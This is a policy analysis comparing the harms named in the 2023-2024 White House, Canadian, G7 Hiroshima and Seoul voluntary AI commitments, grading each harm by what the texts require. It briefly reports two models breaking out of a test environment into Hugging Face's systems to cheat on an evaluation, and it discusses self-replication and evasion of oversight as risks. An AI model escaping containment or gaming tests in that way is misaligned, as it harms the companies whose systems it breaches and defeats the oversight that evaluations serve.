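# Which risks the voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 name, from bias to catastrophe

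## The four sets of commitments and the kinds of harm at issue

In 2023 and 2024, governments issued four sets of voluntary commitments for organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The White House commitments came first, in July 2023, followed by Canada's code in September and the G7's Hiroshima code in October. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Under all four, developers agree to look for dangers in their systems and reduce them.

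The first three texts name particular harms, though not the same ones, while the Seoul commitments refer to "severe risks" without specifying which. People also disagree about whether such texts should name harms that AI systems already cause, catastrophes they might cause later, or both. The choice may decide what anyone can hold a company to. No court enforces these promises as such, so an outsider can do little more than compare what a company promised with what it did, and that is hard to do for a harm the promise never mentions.

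### Who issued the texts and who signed them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises on 21 July 2023, according to PYMNTS's *White House: Big Tech and AI Companies Pledge Safe Development*. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share what they learn about risks, and guard the models' weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy). They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, 2023).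 Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

The promises were narrower than that list suggests. In the July text, promises about particular models applied only to generative models (ones that produce text, images or sound) more powerful than any then on the market. So the promise to test for bias covered none of the models that people were already using. The companies that joined in September signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, under which a model is compared with the most advanced one the company itself has produced. This mattered for a firm some way behind the leaders, because the July wording might never have covered its next model.

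Canada's code applies to a wider group of firms. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched it on 27 September 2023, and its full title refers to the "development and management" of advanced generative AI systems. The code assigns some measures to developers and others to managers, meaning firms that run a system whether or not they built it. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* uses the example of a system that gives inaccurate health advice. The manager should notice the problem, change its own safeguards if that is enough, and otherwise report the incident to the developer, who should track it and update the system.

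The 46 signatories that the Government of Canada (2023) lists include Cohere, IBM, Salesforce and Mastercard, as well as a bank, several research institutes and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are not on the list. The absence of OpenAI, Google and Meta is a little odd, since Canadian officials gave their systems ChatGPT, Bard and Llama as good examples of systems that should follow the code.

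The Hiroshima code is guidance from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. G7 leaders welcomed it on 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to take eleven actions, and companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it.

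The code has no list of signatories. The nearest equivalent is a reporting scheme that the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, opened in February 2025. The OECD's website lists organisations that commit to the code and answer a yearly questionnaire about their practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in the first wave of public reports that April, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* also lists Fayston Preparatory School in that group. By May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under a revised version of the scheme, according to the OECD (2026). Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that every question has an answer but do not verify the substance, although they may remove an organisation that turns out to have acted against its own report.

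The leading developers also made the Seoul commitments, which the two host governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. They included all seven of the original White House companies, along with Cohere, IBM and xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025 there were twenty signatories, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, among them. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

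Some companies appear several times over. Cohere signed the American, Canadian and Seoul texts and has pledged a report under the Hiroshima code.

None of the four texts creates a legal duty of its own. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that voluntary measures carry no penalties, and that in the American case nobody set up a way to monitor the companies' conduct. Governments presented the first three texts as stopgaps. The White House signatories intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code "a critical bridge" to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The G7 wanted organisations to follow its code while governments worked out more lasting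 rules.

In North America, the voluntary commitments were stopgaps, but they have outlasted the government plans behind them. The Canadian bill died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the White House commitments, but nobody rescinded the commitments themselves. Binding rules have since come from other governments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 as laws that increasingly require the kind of safety document the Seoul signatories had promised to write.

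### Red-teaming, thresholds and safety frameworks

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm. A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a poison, get a refusal, and then try again with the request broken into innocent-looking pieces. All four texts mention the practice. What testers find depends largely on what they look for, which is one reason it matters whether a text lists, for example, bias as well as weapons.

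A threshold is a limit that a company sets in advance and that triggers some action if a model crosses it. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Only the Seoul commitments include thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which signatories promise to set thresholds where a severe risk would become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below them.

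The thresholds go into a safety framework, a published policy in which a company says which severe risks it tests for, at what point it must act, and what it will then do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. The companies choose the risks themselves, and the main companies track cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

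### Five names for harm

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as sexual imagery made without a person's consent. In 2024, the White House described image-based sexual abuse as one of the fastest growing harmful uses of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such harms as well documented, although systematic figures on how common and how serious they are remain scarce.

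Societal risk is a looser term. The texts use it for harm to groups or institutions, and their usual examples are bias and discrimination. One case would be software that undervalues homes in neighbourhoods where a minority lives, and US agencies were already working against bias in home valuation in 2023. The word "risk" is slightly misleading, because the White House cited AI's track record as evidence of how large and widespread these dangers could be, so at least part of what it called societal risk had already happened.

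The Seoul commitments use the term "severe risk" without defining it. The next day, ministers gave examples in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), including a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons and a model able to evade human oversight. The ministers hoped to have proposals for the threshold at which a risk becomes severe ready before the next summit, in France. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

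Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage, for instance if a small group engineers a pathogen with a model's help and releases it. None of the four texts uses the word "catastrophic". The Hiroshima code comes closest to naming this risk, with a line about a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of the companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

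Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users cannot direct, correct or stop. One example would be a model that copied itself onto machines its developer could not reach, and the White House signatories promised to test for self-replication. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. They judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August but noted growing evidence of the individual skills involved.

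These five terms describe different aspects of harm, so they do not form a scale from small and current to large and remote. "Present" refers to timing, "severe" and "catastrophic" to size, "societal" to who or what suffers, and "loss of control" to how the harm comes about. A single event can fit several of these descriptions at once.

Disinformation shows the overlap well. People already use AI to manipulate others, although Bengio and colleagues do not find it widespread so far. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing does. Canada's code warns of deception on a larger scale, which could damage democratic and criminal justice systems. It would be hard to argue that such deception was not severe, yet it would consist of the same fake voices and images that count as a present harm when they deceive one person.

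Cyberattacks can also fall on either side. Criminals and state-linked groups use general-purpose AI in their operations. An attack that empties one person's account is an ordinary present harm, whereas one that shut down a region's power supply could be severe by any reasonable standard. AI models can also carry out attacks themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). That cyberattack was both a present harm and a lapse of control, though whether it amounts to *loss* of control depends on the definition used.

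Even experts who try to separate the categories end up mixing them. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 assessment to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. But they kept scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, which are harms that already occur.

The companies at Seoul did not all have the same dangers in mind either. In the UK Government's announcement, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection, praised a step towards managing "the most severe risks of advanced AI". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, welcomed the shift in attention to the most pressing concerns, which he said included misinformation, data security and bias. Both companies had just agreed to write a safety framework about severe risks, but nobody had said whether bias could count as one. The Canadian code would be a better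 way to hold Cohere to Gomez's priorities, because under it developers must test for biased output before release.

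## What each text says, harm by harm

Canada's text requires companies to test for biased output, which is more than most references to harm in the four texts require. Some harms appear only in an introduction, with no action attached. Because of this difference, it makes more sense to grade each mention by what it requires a company to do than to list which text names which harm.

The lowest grade, "mentioned", applies to a harm that appears only in a preamble or in a general pledge with no particular action behind it. The next three grades, in ascending order, cover harms that companies promise to research, to report on publicly, and to test for. The highest grade, "ruled out", applies when a company promises not to build or release a system that causes the harm. The order is debatable, since an outsider may learn more from a duty to report than from a duty to test if a company keeps its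 test results to itself.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, scored 684 US federal documents on a similar scale, which separates brief mentions from passages that set out clear measures. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the higher score, so passing mentions seem to be normal, at least in American documents. The higher score also typically goes to passages of a paragraph or more, which would count against Canada's bias measure, a single row in a table.

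The table shows the highest grade that each harm reaches in each text, using the July 2023 version of the White House commitments.

| Harm | White House commitments | Canada's code | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Tested | Tested | Tested, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Privacy | Researched | Mentioned | Tested, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Disinformation | Not named; labels for AI-made sound and images | Mentioned, as "deception"; a way to detect AI-made content | Tested, "as appropriate" | Not named; labels for AI-made sound and images |
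| Cyberattack using AI | Tested | Not named; covers attacks on the AI system | Tested, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| CBRN | Tested, except nuclear | Not named | Tested, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Loss of control | Tested, as self-replication | Not named | Tested, as self-replication or training other models, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Harm to children | Mentioned | Not named | Researched | Not named |
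| Environmental damage | Not named | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not named |
| Intellectual property | Not named | Not named | Researched; safeguards encouraged | Not named |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The phrase "as appropriate" in the G7's Hiroshima code applies to the whole testing list. The code does not assign anyone else to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides.

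Two of the five grades, "reported" and "ruled out", never appear in the table. No harm is graded "reported" because every harm that a text singles out for public reporting is also on that text's testing list. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments both contain a promise or instruction to hold systems back, but those passages name none of these ten harms, so no harm is graded "ruled out".

### Discrimination: a model that ranks job applicants

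Suppose a developer releases a new language model, an employer uses it to rank job applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men.

Under the July White House text, a developer whose model is powerful enough for the promises to apply should give bias and discrimination "significant attention" when designing its pre-release red-teaming. It should also discuss the model's effects on fairness and bias in a public report, and prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias.

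But none of the eight promises obliges the developer to fix the problem, and the employer has promised nothing. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the companies committed to rolling out AI that mitigates bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. On these harms, the commitments themselves contain only a general promise to manage AI's risks proactively.

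The Government of Canada's code is stricter. Developers who sign it must check their training data for potential biases, test for biased output by several methods before release, and reduce the risk of such output. These duties apply to systems that only businesses use as well as to those open to the public. If the employer runs the system and has signed the code, it must also, as the system's manager, watch for harm and either deal with it or report it.

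The code requires developers of publicly available systems to publish the steps they took to identify and reduce risks, but not the results of their bias tests, so an applicant who suspected discrimination would still have little information.

The Hiroshima code mentions bias more often than the other texts. It says developers should test for bias as appropriate, work with others to reduce it, discuss it in public reports and prioritise research on avoiding it. It also encourages them to manage their training data with bias in mind, and includes a general line about respecting fairness and non-discrimination.

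Even so, *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the Hiroshima code nor the guiding principles behind it explicitly mentions gender, although several of their duties could extend to it. The other three texts have the same gap, since none of them lists the characteristics, such as sex, race or disability, on which a company should compare a system's results. A developer that tested whether its model treats dialects equally could truthfully report that it had tested for bias, even if it never compared results for men and women.

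The reporting scheme attached to the Hiroshima code does not close this gap. *Unmitigated?* (2026) notes that version 2.0 of the scheme, from May 2026, has no question about which AI risks organisations are exposed to or which safeguard addresses which risk. A developer could file a report on how it manages risk without naming discrimination or any other harm.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer of the hiring model would have no duty to test for bias as such. In AGORA's copy of the text, companies commit to red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", and discrimination in hiring is not novel. They also promise to prioritise research on "societal risks", which meant mainly bias in the White House text, but the Seoul text omits the examples given there. A company could choose to set a threshold for large-scale discrimination, but the text doesn't require it.

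### Privacy as a matter for research

Researchers at MIT classified about 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on AI, and loss of privacy was among the five risks that appeared in the most documents. The ranking is rough, because most of the documents were American and the language model that classified them tended to mark risks as covered when they weren't. Still, the treatment of privacy in the White House, Canadian and Seoul texts looks thin by comparison.

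The July White House text begins by stating that earning people's trust means strengthening privacy protections. In the promises themselves, privacy is a topic for research and something that companies "commit generally" to advancing. The companies did not promise to check whether a model can repeat someone's phone number or medical history from its training data, or to report on that risk.

The Hiroshima code suggests testing and adjusting systems so that they do not reveal confidential or sensitive information, though only as something that appropriate data measures "could include". Its testing list mentions privacy twice, once alongside discrimination as a possible breach of data protection law and once as a threat to human rights. Under the code, developers should also discuss threats to personal data in their public reports and, where appropriate, disclose privacy policies that cover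 what users type into their systems.

Canada's code mentions privacy in one sentence of its introduction, but none of its measures address it. The introduction also says that the code does not change existing legal obligations, such as those under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the country's privacy statute for businesses. A Canadian whose data leaked would therefore rely on the statute, not the code. The Seoul text does not mention personal privacy.

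### Disinformation and the labelling of AI content

Only the Hiroshima code uses the word "disinformation". Its list of risks to test for includes facilitating disinformation, which it treats as a threat to democratic values and human rights. Companies also commit to prioritising research on avoiding disinformation.

This emphasis reflects what worried G7 governments at the time. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* reports that Japan, which held the group's presidency, surveyed the members during the negotiations, and that false information and the manipulation of public opinion were their top concerns about generative AI. A September statement by the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) also listed disinformation among the members' key concerns, along with intellectual property, privacy and fairness. The code that leaders welcomed the next month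 included all of these.

The White House signatories promised to develop watermarks or provenance data (a record attached to a file that shows where it came from) so that people can tell when sound or images come from AI. They also promised tools for checking whether a file came from their own systems. The White House fact sheet says the aim is to reduce "fraud and deception", but those words are not in the commitments.

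The promise has large gaps as protection against disinformation. It does not cover text, so a model could write false news stories that carry no label. It applies only to publicly available systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking method. The provenance data should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. If a fake recording of a candidate circulated before an election, a journalist might learn which company's system had produced it but not who was responsible. A label also identifies only where content came from, so labeled content can still be false.

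Canada's code warns of damage to democratic and criminal justice systems. It requires developers to provide a free and reliable way to detect content generated by their publicly available systems, starting with sound and images. Managers must make sure that any system a person could mistake for a human is clearly identified as AI, which would at least help against a chatbot that poses as a voter. The code does not require developers to test for such deception.

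The Seoul commitments keep the promise to label AI-made sound and images, without giving any reason for it.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

The July White House text covers both the use of AI systems to attack other computers and attacks on the AI systems themselves. Companies promise to test how far their models help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, and to protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal staff. The text also acknowledges that the ability to find weaknesses has defensive uses, since it can help the software's owner repair them. A high score on the tests is therefore not by itself a reason to remove the ability.

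The Hiroshima code repeats this almost word for word, but Canada's code mentions only attacks on the AI system. Developers must assess cyber-security risk, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The Government of Canada's FAQ confirms that this measure covers cyber incidents. The code's general duties to assess malicious use and create safeguards against it would apply to a developer whose model writes working malware, but the code does not name that danger. The Seoul text uses the word "cybersecurity" only about protecting model weights.

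The White House text calls for companies to examine whether a system can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons, which is a narrower test than whether it contains any dangerous information. A chatbot adds little by repeating a textbook passage on bacteria, but it may turn a novice's failed attempt into a successful one by working out why their bacterial culture keeps dying.

The White House list covers biological, chemical and radiological risks but omits nuclear ones without explanation. The Hiroshima code adds nuclear risks and mentions non-state actors. Canada's code and the Seoul commitments name no weapons. Under the Seoul commitments, however, a company's thresholds should align with international agreements that its home government has joined, which for many governments would include the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

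The White House signatories promised to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, only as far as they could do so responsibly. Their promise to discuss fairness and bias has no such exception. The exception is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a toxin could serve as instructions, but it leaves outsiders with the least information about some of the gravest harms on the list.

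The White House and Hiroshima lists both include AI's capacity to control physical systems, and the Hiroshima code adds interference with critical infrastructure. The last item on the Hiroshima list, a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, specifies no cause, so it could apply to a power cut, a bank run or an epidemic. This wording seems to cover almost any catastrophe, but its breadth also makes it hard to think of a test that would satisfy it.

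### Loss of control: a model that copies itself

None of the four texts uses the phrase "loss of control", but the White House and Hiroshima texts name one form it might take, self-replication. For example, a developer could give a new model access to its servers to run software jobs, and during a test the model could copy its own weights to a rented machine and start a second version of itself.

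The White House signatories promised to look for self-replication. Their text refers to the "capacity" for it, so a developer should check whether a model can copy itself, even if it never does so unprompted. If it can, the developer should work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments, and should include the evaluation in its public report if it can do so responsibly, but the commitments don't prevent it from releasing the model.

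The Hiroshima code also lists self-replication as a risk, and adds the risk of models training other models. This addition is useful because a system could pass its abilities or flaws to a successor without copying any files. The code goes beyond testing, as organisations also commit to work with others on measures to reduce the listed risks. As with discrimination, though, developers only have to test for these risks if they consider it appropriate.

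The provision in Canada's code that comes closest to covering a model that copies itself is the duty to assess "reasonably foreseeable" adverse impacts. The code's "Human Oversight and Monitoring" principle deals with people watching for harmful uses and effects after release. A developer might have argued in 2023 that a model copying itself was not reasonably foreseeable, although the White House had already included it in a list of risks for seven of the leading companies.

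The Seoul text does not mention self-replication either, but the text could have the most serious consequences for this developer. Its promises about thresholds, including the promise to hold a model back, would apply only if the developer had chosen to include self-replication among the severe risks in its safety framework. The developer would then also have to monitor how close its models were coming to the threshold. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit included autonomous replication in their examples of severe risk, but the companies' promises do not refer to those examples.

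### What the texts rule out

The Hiroshima code also has a passage on when not to develop or deploy AI, and it is broader than the one from Seoul. Before listing its eleven actions, the code tells organisations not to build or release advanced AI in ways that weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, "promote criminal misuse", or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights. On a natural reading, this covers both a hiring model that discriminates and a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a toxin.

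The passage sets no threshold or procedure. Criminals already use general-purpose AI, so a strict reading of "promote criminal misuse" might keep nearly every capable chatbot off the market, and developers are unlikely to read it that way. A looser reading lets each company decide how much harm is too much. The Seoul commitments have the opposite weakness, because they set out a fairly detailed procedure but name no harm to apply it to.

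Neither the White House commitments nor Canada's code bars the release of a model that performed badly in its tests, although a company following Canada's code would first have to take proportionate measures to reduce the risks. So none of the four texts contains a promise to withhold a system because of a specific named harm, which is the commitment a critic might most want.

### How the White House list softened in September 2023

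The eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 agreed to the same list of dangers, but with the new condition that they would give these dangers significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A line added to the introduction explains that priorities among risks depend on what each AI system can do.

Limiting tests to relevant risks made sense for some of the new companies. A developer of image generators such as Stability has little reason to test whether its pictures help people build a radiological weapon. But the condition covers every item on the list, including bias, and the text leaves each company to decide which items are relevant. The condition is also slightly circular, because a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it. A company that assumes its model cannot replicate itself could skip the test that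 would show whether it can.

The September text also adds that red-teaming and information sharing should be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The July text had treated privacy mainly as a subject for research, but companies could now also cite it as a reason to limit testing. The reference to contracts may matter more in practice, since a company can write its own contracts. A supplier of business software could agree with a customer to keep outside testers away from a system built on that customer's data.

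For companies that agreed to the September wording, every "tested" in the table's White House column would become "tested, where relevant". That is close to "as appropriate", the phrase the G7 adopted a month later.

### Harms that few texts name

The White House commitments mention children twice, in the opening statement and in a general pledge about "protecting children". Under the Hiroshima code, companies should prioritise research on protecting children. Canada's code and the Seoul commitments do not mention them.

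The Hiroshima code includes a pledge to manage AI's own environmental and climate impacts and a call to use AI against the climate crisis. The White House commitments present climate change as a problem for AI to help solve and do not mention the electricity AI consumes. The Seoul text refers only to the world's greatest challenges. Such neglect is common, since environmental harm was among the least covered risks in the MIT collection.

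The White House text protects only the companies' intellectual property. The companies promise to treat their unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", but the text does not mention the writers and artists whose work may have trained those models. The Hiroshima code's eleventh action, on data, encourages safeguards for copyright-protected content. The ten draft principles in the G7 ministers' September statement had no equivalent, but the ministers had said they would keep considering copyright and data protection.

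None of the four texts mentions emotional dependence on chatbots. The closest measure is labelling systems as AI, which Canada's code requires and the Hiroshima code encourages. Labelling would do little for someone who knows their companion is a machine and still cannot stop talking to it. The texts also don't mention sexual imagery made without consent. The White House later addressed it in a separate set of voluntary commitments from AI developers and data providers, as Wang and colleagues record.

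### Canada's consultation on what to include

Of the four texts, Canada's has the best public record of debate over which harms to include. The industry department, ISED, held seven roundtables between 10 August and 15 September 2023 and received 24 written submissions. In total, it heard from 92 stakeholder groups and individuals, according to ISED's *What We Heard*. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, but none signed the finished code.

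Some participants wanted the code to also cover areas such as privacy, copyright and the environment. Others objected that existing laws, such as the privacy statute and the Copyright Act, already dealt with these issues. They feared that further guidance on legally regulated matters would cause confusion, and they wanted a code specific enough to be useful before the planned AI law arrived. ISED did not say who held these views. The participants included the federal privacy commissioner's office and organisations representing actors, songwriters and screen composers, all of which had a clear interest in whether the code covered privacy or copyright.

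The objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. If a statute already protects personal data, a voluntary promise to protect it adds little that a court could use. But a statute may not specify what an AI developer should test before release, and the code could have done that without changing anyone's legal obligations. Existing law also covers discrimination, yet the code has two measures on bias.

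The draft that went out for consultation, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), did not mention privacy, copyright or the environment. The final code has a sentence on privacy in its introduction and a general commitment to prioritise environmental sustainability, but it still does not mention copyright. The dispute over whether to broaden the code ended, roughly, with some added wording but no new measures.

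The final version is also less specific than the draft about other harms. The draft asked developers and deployers to prevent malicious uses of their systems, and gave two examples, impersonating real people and "spearfishing" (normally spelled spear-phishing), or sending a message written to trick a particular person. It also gave medical and legal advice as examples of harmful inappropriate use. The final measures refer only to inappropriate or malicious use in general, and impersonation appears only in the introduction, which gives imitated voices as an example of the danger of deception.

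The duty to deal with biased output narrowed as well. In the draft, it applied to developers, deployers and operators. Several roundtable participants stressed that companies should assess bias throughout a system's life. Others asked whether "operators" included end users and argued that, if so, the duty should not apply to them. In the final code, only developers have to test for biased output, and only before release. Managers have a general duty to watch for harmful effects afterwards.

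Some participants thought the code should apply mainly to "frontier systems", in line with American efforts, and some wanted it to address threats that such systems might pose in the future. Those consulted included two AI safety groups, AI Governance and Safety Canada and the Campaign for AI Safety. The final code covers a much wider range of systems, and none of its measures mentions weapons or a system escaping human control.

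## What the Seoul wording removed, and where the missing harms went

The Seoul commitments condense the White House promises into an opening paragraph. In it, the signatories agree to follow current best practices in frontier AI safety, and they list eight, which match the White House headings in the same order. The promises to protect model weights and to reward people who report flaws are almost word for word the same. The other six changed, some only slightly, and none of the eight now names a particular harm.

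The table compares the headings in the White House text, which are the same in the July and September 2023 versions, with the list in AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments.

| White House heading | Kept in the Seoul list | Dropped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing | "Misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns" became "severe and novel threats"; the examples "bio" and "cyber" went |
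| Information sharing | The promise to work towards it | Who should share, and what they should share |
| Protecting model weights | All of it | Nothing |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | All of it | Nothing |
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | The promise to develop and deploy labels | Watermarks and provenance data as methods |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Discussion of societal risks, "such as effects on fairness and bias" |
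| Research on societal risks | The promise to prioritise it | Bias, discrimination and privacy as topics |
| Using AI for great challenges | The whole promise | "Society's" challenges became "the world's" |

### Shortening or narrowing

Some of these cuts look like ordinary editing. The White House headings total about 160 words and the Seoul list about 105, and three of the Seoul promises end where the original continued with "including". One of these is the promise to label AI-made content, which lost its mention of watermarking. A company that disliked watermarking might have welcomed that cut, but it has nothing to do with preferring catastrophic risks to present harms.

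The change to the information-sharing promise is even stronger evidence that the drafters were not trying to concentrate the Seoul text on catastrophe. The White House signatories had agreed to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities", but the Seoul text dropped those words. A drafter who wanted to concentrate on catastrophe would have kept them, and would have had little reason to leave research on societal risks in the list.

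Other details are missing because of the format. The White House text has explanatory paragraphs under its headings, which list the dangers to test for in detail, including self-replication, and contain the general pledge to protect children. The Seoul list has no such paragraphs. People who worry mainly about catastrophe noticed gaps too. In a forum post, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Zach Stein-Perlman was sorry to find no mention of alignment, control or scheming (an AI system hiding its real aims from the people who oversee it).

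The red-teaming promise doesn't fit this explanation. If the drafters had shortened it like the others, it would have ended after "models and systems", a complete promise on its own. Instead they added "for severe and novel threats", though neither "severe" nor "novel" appears in the White House commitments. "For a range of risks" would have taken the same number of words and kept bias and everyday misuse within the promise.

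The new phrase gives a company two reasons to leave out a danger. A criminal who clones a teenager's voice to get money from a grandparent is using a familiar trick, and each theft harms one family, so a developer could decide that the threat is neither novel nor severe. It is also unclear what a company should do about a threat that is novel or severe but not both, such as a large cyberattack that relies on well-known methods.

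The research promise also narrowed, from the societal risks of "AI systems" in the White House commitments to those of "frontier AI models and systems" in the Seoul text. Research on an older, simpler program that screens tenants would count under the White House wording but not the Seoul one. The change probably just reflects the scope of the Seoul text, which covers only frontier AI.

So routine shortening could explain why the reporting and research promises no longer mention bias, but the drafters seem to have chosen a narrower purpose for red-teaming. That choice fits the UK government's approach to its own summit in November 2023. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and discrimination.

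The Seoul wording did not cancel the promises of companies that had already signed the White House text. The UK Government presented the Seoul commitments as building on those promises and on the Hiroshima code. But seven of the first sixteen Seoul signatories had never signed the White House text: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They agreed to only one of the two lists, the Seoul one, which leaves out bias, discrimination and privacy.

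### Thresholds for severe risks alone

The Seoul text's additions narrowed it more than its cuts did. The White House commitments gave companies much the same duty to test for bias as for biological risks, and did not oblige them to hold a model back whatever either test found. The Seoul signatories promised to hold a model back in extreme cases and to explain how they chose their thresholds, but these duties, like the safety frameworks, cover only severe risks.

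Stein-Perlman summarized the commitments as basically a promise by the companies to write responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for its safety framework. He considered this more real than almost any other kind of commitment, but doubted that many people read such policies closely or checked whether companies followed them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, saw voluntary commitments as a way to set minimum measures against the most serious risks from frontier AI.

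The Seoul text also requires less openness about societal risks. Companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six of its eight numbered paragraphs. Those six cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and internal responsibility. Research on societal risks appears only in the list of best practices, so a company that did no such research would have no specific duty to disclose that.

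The first numbered paragraph is broader than the rest. In it, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models, and the word "severe" does not appear. A job applicant ranked too low by a biased hiring model could argue that this covers discrimination, but the developer could still find the bias, record it and release the model anyway.

Thresholds do not have to work this way. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published seven months before the Seoul summit, describes nine practices for developers and traces six of them to the July 2023 commitments. One of the other three is to set risk thresholds and prepare to pause if a model reaches them without the agreed safeguards. The document's examples of what a threshold might cover are cyberattacks and fraud.

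It is easy to imagine a threshold for a present harm such as fraud. A company might hold back a voice model if testers could get it to impersonate a bank's staff in more than a set share of attempts. The officials also wanted companies to try to assess all plausible and consequential risks, including "low-probability risks of severe harm". At Seoul, companies had to set thresholds only for severe risks.

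The British paper also shows that officials could use short headings and still name harms. Most of its nine headings are shorter than the Seoul promises, but the text below them covers bias and discrimination in testing, including a model's influence on decisions about people. Its research topics include privacy, false information, psychological harm and online child sexual abuse. The comparison has limits, because companies could choose which parts of the paper to adopt, if any, so officials could name as many harms as they liked.

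### Where privacy, disinformation and bias went

Governments and companies at the summit wrote about other harms mostly in separate documents. South Korea, as co-host, broadened the discussions beyond safety to innovation and inclusivity, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, and all three became official themes.

On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. They called for cooperation to protect human rights and privacy, and supported policies that promote gender diversity and environmentally sustainable technology. The Australian Department of Industry reproduces the text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

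The leaders said they would continue to support putting the Hiroshima code into practice, which does name bias and disinformation. They "welcome" the OECD's updated principles on AI but only "note" the companies' new Seoul commitments, which in diplomatic language usually signals weaker support. The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex on safety science, mentions monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" as a possible area for cooperation but gives no examples.

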